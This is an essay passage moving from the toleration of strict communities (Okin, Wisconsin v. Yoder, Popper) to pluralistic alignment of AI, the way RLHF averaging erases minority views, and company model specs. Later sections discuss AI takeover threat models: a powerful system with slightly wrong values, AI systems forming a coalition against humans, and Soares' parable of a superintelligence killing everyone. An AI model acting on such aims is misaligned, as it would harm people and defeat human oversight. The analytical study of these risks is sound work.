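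Okin's critics replied that she exaggerated how patriarchal minority cultures are compared with Western ones, and that many religious women value their traditions and argue about them from within. Khader's warning against treating such women as brainwashed applies here. But Okin can accept that many women stay willingly and still object to rules that give the others no realistic way out. Galston defends broad toleration of illiberal groups but asks for much of what Okin wants. He thinks people can really leave only if they know about other ways of life, can assess them, have not had their minds controlled, and have learned enough to manage outside the group.

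### Wisconsin v. Yoder

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court considered how much a community must teach its children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school beyond the eighth grade, and a local court fined each father five dollars. The fathers believed high school would draw the children away from God and the community at the age when they should be learning to farm and keep house.

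The Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for the children but might threaten the survival of the Amish community. Wisconsin argued that those who later left would be unprepared for the outside world. Burger thought this speculative, because the Amish already gave their children practical training and habits of hard work.

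Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without considering the children's. He accepted the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified that her own religion opposed high school. The other two children had not testified, and he wanted a court to hear from them before deciding their cases. One of them might have hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut, and leaving school at 14 may have ruled that out. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had claimed the children wanted to attend high school.

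Douglas was right that the children had the most to lose, but asking them what they want is a weak safeguard. A girl of 15 whose father is on trial may say what her family needs her to say. Even if she is sincere, she may want only the kind of life she has seen. Joel Feinberg later argued, partly in response to the case, that children have a "right to an open future", so adults should not close off important choices before a child can make them. No upbringing can keep every future open, since a child who practises the violin every evening cannot spend those evenings training as a swimmer. A more realistic aim is for children to reach adulthood able to choose among several good lives, including some outside their community.

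Nozick saw the difficulty too. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* quotes him as requiring that children somehow learn about "the range of alternatives in the world", and adds that he didn't specify how. If each valley in World A had to teach its children about the other 99, some would leave and a few valleys might empty. A defender of freedom should accept that outcome. Communitarians would find it harder to accept, and someone who values variety for the world's sake would have to weigh the lost ways of life against the better lives of those who left.

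### Making people different against their will

If too little variety is a loss, a government might be tempted to impose more. Suppose it assigned every newborn by lottery to one of the hundred ways of life and used the police to keep people in them. The country would look just like World B. But a woman assigned to falconry who would rather bake bread has the same complaint as a baker whom a uniform state has put in a factory. A defender of freedom would say that this government had committed the same wrong as the uniform state.

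Kahane has to give a more mixed answer. He thinks people can have individuality without autonomy, so he should accept that the falconer gains something from being unlike her neighbours, provided there is something good about falconry. But he also describes seeking a distinctive position among other people as a proper exercise of autonomy, and the ministry has chosen her position for her. The ministry would therefore still harm her through coercion, even though it would spare her the harm of sameness.

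On the impersonal view, the ministry might well improve the world, but that would not entitle it to assign people their lives. Communitarians would object most strongly, because the lottery would take children away from their parents' way of life.

No state has tried this, but some have compelled difference between groups. South Africa's apartheid governments assigned black people to ethnic "homelands", gave them separate and inferior schools, and called the policy "separate development". Their purpose was to keep land and power for white people, so we can learn little about compelled difference itself from the suffering they caused. But the policy does show how easily rulers can use the language of protecting cultures to keep people subordinate.

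Quebec is a much milder and more difficult case. Since 1977 the province has required most children in publicly funded schools to study in French until the end of secondary school. The law helps Quebec stay different from the rest of North America by making the children within Quebec more alike. Charles Taylor defended such policies because they ensure that later generations will include French speakers, which merely offering French lessons would not. French-speaking parents who want an English public school for their child lose a choice that English-speaking families often have.

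Governments can usually protect variety more gently, by paying for minority-language teachers and broadcasters or by exempting small groups from rules that would destroy them. People with no interest in the threatened way of life then pay a little more tax, but they are not forced to adopt that way of life themselves.

### Tolerating intolerant groups

A pluralist who tolerates strict communities may find that some of them would abolish pluralism if they could. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in 1945 that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance. He thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant doctrines as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed the right to use force against those who answer arguments with fists or pistols. Rawls similarly would restrict an intolerant sect only when others had good reason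 to believe that their own security and freedom were in danger.

Both were thinking mainly about threats to outsiders, whereas Okin and Douglas worried about members. Nozick's later work offers a minimum that protects outsiders and members alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a society should use coercion only to demand an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference. By that standard, a valley may preach that everyone else is damned, but it may not beat its members, lock them in or attack its neighbours.

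This minimum is about right for adults who know about other ways of living and have somewhere to go, and most of the five views support it. But it is too little for children, who did not choose to join and can't leave. A community can keep its daughters illiterate without using violence or confining them, but their right to leave later is then almost worthless. A state that tolerates strict communities of adults can reasonably insist on schooling and medical care for their children, and on a minimum age for marriage.

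Shunning is harder to deal with. The Amish may refuse to eat with someone who has accepted baptism and then left, and fear of losing one's family can stop a person from leaving as effectively as a fence. A state can't order relatives to eat with those who leave, though it can give them housing, schooling and a share of any property they helped to build.

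## Whether AI systems should have diverse values

People from strict villages and from mixed cities can now ask the same few AI systems the same question. Anyone who wants a plural world may therefore want AI to be plural too, but that could mean several things. One AI system could serve people with different values. Companies, governments and communities could build many systems whose own values differ. Or, if AI systems can have experiences, they could live in ways no human has, adding to the variety of lives in the world.

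A person can support one of these proposals without the others. A single chatbot might serve Catholics and atheists equally well and still be the only kind of AI in existence, while a hundred rival systems might each press a single outlook on all its users.

### One question, three kinds of answer

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals or values people want them to have. Pluralistic alignment means designing them to represent or serve many sets of human values instead of one average. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues divided it into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

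Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether he needs to smack his son to bring him up properly. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary. More than 130 jurisdictions allow it at home, although the World Health Organization links it to harm to children's development and mental health.

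Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable. If asked about smacking, the chatbot might report that health researchers advise against it, that some parents defend an occasional light smack, and that others think any blow violates a child's rights. Someone still has to decide whether the view that smacking is necessary belongs in the range.

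A steerable system answers from whatever outlook the user or developer selects. If a conservative church sets it up, it might tell the father that loving discipline sometimes includes a smack. A children's charity could make the same system tell him never to smack his child.

A distributional system gives each answer as often as people in some population hold it. If it matched UNICEF's estimate and a thousand parents separately asked it whether smacking is necessary, about 300 would be told yes and about 700 no. That would help a researcher simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to advise parents, because luck would decide which answer each one got.

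A defender of freedom has most reason to want the Overton answer, which presents the range of reasonable views, because it may show the father options he had not considered. Steering a chatbot toward a community's values helps people keep a shared way of life, but in a strict community the elders may be the ones who steer it. A girl who asked the colony's chatbot whether she could study medicine would then get the same answer the elders had already given her.

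### How averaging erases a minority

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score, called the reward. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

Suppose answer A says that smacking is unnecessary and answer B says that it is necessary, and 70 per cent of the raters prefer A. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, relates their choices to the two rewards:

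P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For this to equal 0.7, the gap between the rewards must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The size of the gap still depends on how large the minority is. But if the developer only maximises reward, the chatbot gives answer A every time.

Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If it used to give the two answers equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best it can do is to give them in the ratio

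A : B = (7/3)^(1/β) : 1

When β is 1, the ratio is 7 to 3, so the minority keeps its share. When β is 0.1, it is about 4,800 to 1, so a view that three in ten raters favoured almost disappears, even though nobody tried to suppress it.

The minority's view can also disappear before training begins. Bao, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that some developers filter out examples on which raters disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. Others settle each example by majority vote, which can produce an outlook that nobody holds. If three raters answer three questions, and each says no to a different one and yes to the other two, the majority vote is yes on all three, even though no rater answered that way. Bao and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population, though voting may not have been the cause.

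Bao and colleagues also tested whether four current models notice when a request involves conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2 per cent if partial successes count. They wrote the 91 test requests to contain such difficulties, so we cannot infer how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Leibo's quilt

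Some people who work on alignment hope that disagreement about values would largely disappear if everyone thought well enough. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had developed further together.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) argues against relying on that hope. The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who contrasted sewing many different pieces together with getting a clearer view of something true and deep. The paper also uses Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theory, which holds that people disagree because they lack information or reason badly, and conflict theory, which holds that they disagree because their interests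 and values differ. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information would settle some disagreements, but think many would remain.

One reason Leibo and colleagues give is that deep disagreements have lasted through centuries of intellectual progress. Another is that people disagree about what makes an argument good. Some look to experiments or logic, and others to scripture or the wisdom of elders, so they may share no method for reaching agreement. Leibo and colleagues also fear that anyone who claims to know what all rational people would want has an excuse to dismiss those who want something else. Even people who want to prevent human extinction disagree about what sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life must survive.

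Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question of how people can live together. Legislators can pass laws without sharing values because they follow the same procedures. An AI system could likewise follow the norms of its setting. An assistant for comedy writers may risk a mildly offensive joke, while one that answers a company's technical queries should not. A single system for every setting would have to be bland enough for the least tolerant one. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the systems they use, within wider limits, and users, developers, platforms and regulators to share the decisions.

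The argument from history is the weakest of these. Nobody has had the knowledge or the time that Yudkowsky imagined, so past disagreement is little evidence of what people would want if they had both. Some disagreements, including over slavery, have also narrowed. But developers have to serve people who disagree now, even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of reflection.

Letting communities shape AI also raises Okin's question about who speaks for a community. A developer who asked only a community's leaders what its chatbot should say would repeat the French officials' mistake about polygamy.

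### A floor under the disagreements

Kazeev and Phan would give communities less say, because they think people's actual preferences often keep bad institutions going. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. Like Elster's fox, people in such places have adapted to what they can get. Each of them may be wise to use connections, but an AI system that coached everyone to do so would help keep hiring unfair.

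Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no user or culture could change. A system should aim at competence, which means solving the person's real problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It may not give up honesty for a better result, so it must not exaggerate a claim about a medicine even if doing so would make a patient take it more reliably. When no answer meets all these requirements, the system can decline to answer.

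Above the floor, they accept pluralism about conventions, so an assistant should find out which country's law governs a contract before saying whether a court would enforce it. They also accept it about choices with no demonstrably correct answer, such as how much weight to give family when planning a career. For these choices they recommend Overton pluralism. They would not let a system treat bribery as acceptable wherever most people practise it.

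Honesty and lawfulness can conflict. For example, the European "right to be forgotten" requires search companies to leave out some true information about people. Kazeev and Phan would permit the omission if the company disclosed the rule as far as the law allowed. A system that states a falsehood on a government's orders does not meet their minimum standard.

The obvious objection is that the floor is itself a product of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan admit that they belong to a tradition, but reply that their standards can be checked against something other than opinion. One can compare a factual claim with the world, or a business plan with what happens to the business, without asking how many people approve. Kazeev and Phan think views about the proper role of women can't be checked this way.

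This reply defends accuracy well, but the smacking case shows a gap in Kazeev and Phan's position. They cite the popularity of smacking as a reason not to let AI reproduce local values, yet their floor doesn't clearly exclude it. To be accurate, the chatbot must report the evidence of harm, but smacking is legal in many countries. They also say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result. A father in one of those countries who has read the evidence and still puts obedience first could ask for advice on smacking without asking for anything false, dishonest or unlawful.

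A government could also enforce a law against homosexuality openly and predictably. Kazeev and Phan say that respecting the rule of law does not mean obeying every statute. But to explain what is wrong with this law, they need a moral claim about how people may treat one another, which no benchmark will settle.

Leibo and colleagues need moral limits too, since they accept that peaceful coexistence often depends on condemning acts such as war crimes. They see these limits as rules that people have made and must keep defending. Kazeev and Phan want limits that anyone could check. This is often possible for honesty and accuracy, but protecting children and minorities will have to rest on rules that some people reject.

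### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from them, calls for "balanced perspectives" where relevant and professional reticence about contested political topics such as abortion. The stated reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. The constitution therefore favours approaches unlikely to lead to "a homogenization of views". This default is close to Overton pluralism, though a business can turn it off, for example to help students practise arguing one side of a debate.

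OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on letting users and developers steer the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they can change a model's tone, format and "even point-of-view within safety boundaries". They cannot override a smaller set of hard rules, which mostly forbid things like helping to cause physical harm. OpenAI does not want its models to judge for themselves which instructions are good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". When it introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted models to answer politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

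OpenAI also lets users override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction. Kazeev and Phan would let a model draft a persuasive speech on request, but not assert a claim that it represents as false.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully match its Spec. A company that asks its model for balance still takes sides, because it has to decide which questions are open. For example, a chatbot that presents smacking children as a matter of opinion may sound evasive in Sweden, which banned it in 1979, while one that treats it as clearly wrong may sound foreign in a country where most adults approve of it. Pourdavood notes in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026) that particular groups of people write these constitutions, so the models may reflect those people's culture.

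In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an AI system is only ever aligned enough for some people, with drawbacks that may fall on others. He therefore wants institutions through which the people affected can challenge a developer's choices.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but they warn that a system which quietly pushed everyone towards a few values would be paternalistic, even if its developers meant well. They would let each user decide whether a system should just follow her instructions or hold her to her own long-term aims.

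### Many systems and one mistake

If most people take advice from one AI system, an error in its values affects nearly everyone at once. Building many systems with different values would limit the damage, much as a society can reduce the risk of moral error by including people with different moral outlooks. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly want "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of a single authority.

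But more systems mean more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of having badly mistaken values. With one system, there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody depends on a bad one. With ten systems whose faults are independent, the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion, while the chance that at least one is bad is 65 per cent. Ten systems are much safer than one if people can recognise a bad system and switch to another, but more dangerous if any bad system could start a war or spread a deadly virus.

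The faults may not be independent, either. Models from rival companies already give similar answers, so ten systems might share one mistake.

Much also depends on how much power each system has. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the fear, held by Yudkowsky and others, that an all-powerful AI system whose values were only slightly wrong would make the future almost worthless. Carlsmith points out that this argument seems to apply to people as well. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it. Neither has to worry much about the other at present because neither has that power. Carlsmith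 concludes that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power.

He does not think a balance among many AI systems would be enough. A system that wanted only staples and another that wanted only thumbtacks might trade peacefully with each other and take everything from humans, who would have nothing to offer them. One reader of the essay replies that newcomers with different values are not usually a threat. As the human population grows, each of us holds a smaller share of power among people with different aims, and we are not obviously worse off. The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems gain more by cooperating with people than by pushing them aside. The reader accepts that things could go very badly if the systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

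Conflict depends on what the values are as well as how much they differ. Carlsmith observes that two complete egoists are at odds because each wants things for himself. Two AI systems that each sought as much land as possible for their owners would have good reason to fight, even though their aims were similar. If one system sought land and the other music, both might get most of what they sought.

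Leibo and colleagues would manage such conflicts through monitoring, penalties and institutions that stop anybody from gaining overwhelming power. Human societies restrain powerful people this way, with mixed success. But the institutions work only while those who support them are stronger than those who do not, so most of the powerful AI systems would have to respect them. A world with many AI systems would therefore be safest if they differed in what they recommended and pursued but nearly all refused to attack or coerce people. Nozick set a similar minimum of non-interference for communities.

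### Lives that no human being has led

MacAskill's Saturation View gives a reason to want diverse AI minds for their own sake, if they can have experiences. On that view, a future with only human lives and lives derived from them might miss most of the value it could have had, even if those lives were all joyful and very different from one another. They could still cover only a small part of the range of possible good experiences.

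If human-like lives could cover only 5 per cent of the landscape, and every part of it could be equally valuable, then such lives could never give the world more than 5 per cent of the greatest possible value, however many of them there were.

Nobody knows what share of the kinds of experience worth having human-like lives already include, but it might be most of them. With the soft saturation that MacAskill prefers, the ceiling would also make little difference until there were an astronomical number of similar lives.

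Kahane measures individuality by adding up a person's differences from everyone else. If "everyone" includes AI minds, adding a million strange ones would make each member of a uniform human colony more distinct by this measure, though nothing in the colony had changed. That seems a poor remedy for the colony's sameness, and it gives Kahane another reason to compare a person only with the people around them.

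### Variety will not come by default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would welcome a future full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand. But he does not expect an AI system to create such a future unless its makers succeed in giving it that aim. In one of his parables, human travellers meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who would like to kill them and take their resources. The humans are puzzled because they assume conscious beings naturally respect one another, and the drones answer that this is a human trait.

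Soares argues that concern for other kinds of mind is one of our own values, and that being smarter would not lead an AI system to adopt it. In a second parable, a superintelligent system kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex and no two are alike, but the puppets feel nothing and there is no audience. Such a universe would have no value even on the Saturation View, because its endless variety would not include varied lives.

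Soares says he is mostly stating his position here, not arguing for it. Elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, he predicts that the first artificial minds will have a tangle of conflicting drives, and that their eventual aims will depend on exactly how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this sounds like a description of people. If people can work through their inner conflicts and still care about others, perhaps some AI systems can too, although they would start from much less familiar drives.

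Not everyone values variety. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, and so might replay its best experience forever. He thought such a future would be worthless. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be content with it. A developer who made AI systems care about variety would be choosing one human outlook over another.

### Choosing the values of later minds

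Carlsmith is uneasy about how much control this kind of choice involves. His worry comes partly from Robin Hanson, who accuses people who warn about AI of wanting too much control over the values that will shape the future. If even a small error in those values would ruin everything, the present generation has a reason to control them very tightly. By the same reasoning, each person should distrust everybody else, and even her own later self, since a book or a love affair might change what she values.

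Carlsmith rejects that extreme. He thinks many people would do much better with great power than the argument implies. In his view, those who hold good values need enough power to protect those values, but they do not need to rule everything.

A generation that made all later minds share its opinions would resemble the technicians who condition children in Huxley's *Brave New World*. The comparison is imperfect, because developers cannot leave an AI's values entirely up to the AI. If they don't choose any values for it, the training data and the raters will determine them. Parents also cannot avoid influencing a daughter, but they can teach her not to hurt people and let her decide whether to become a farmer or a sailor.

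Developers could follow the parents' example by setting a few fixed limits that protect others and otherwise leaving AI systems free to differ. But they might choose the wrong limits, and to correct that mistake they would have to keep the power to change a system's values after it had begun to act on them. If the system could have experiences and a life of its own, using that power would raise the same objection as reconditioning a person.
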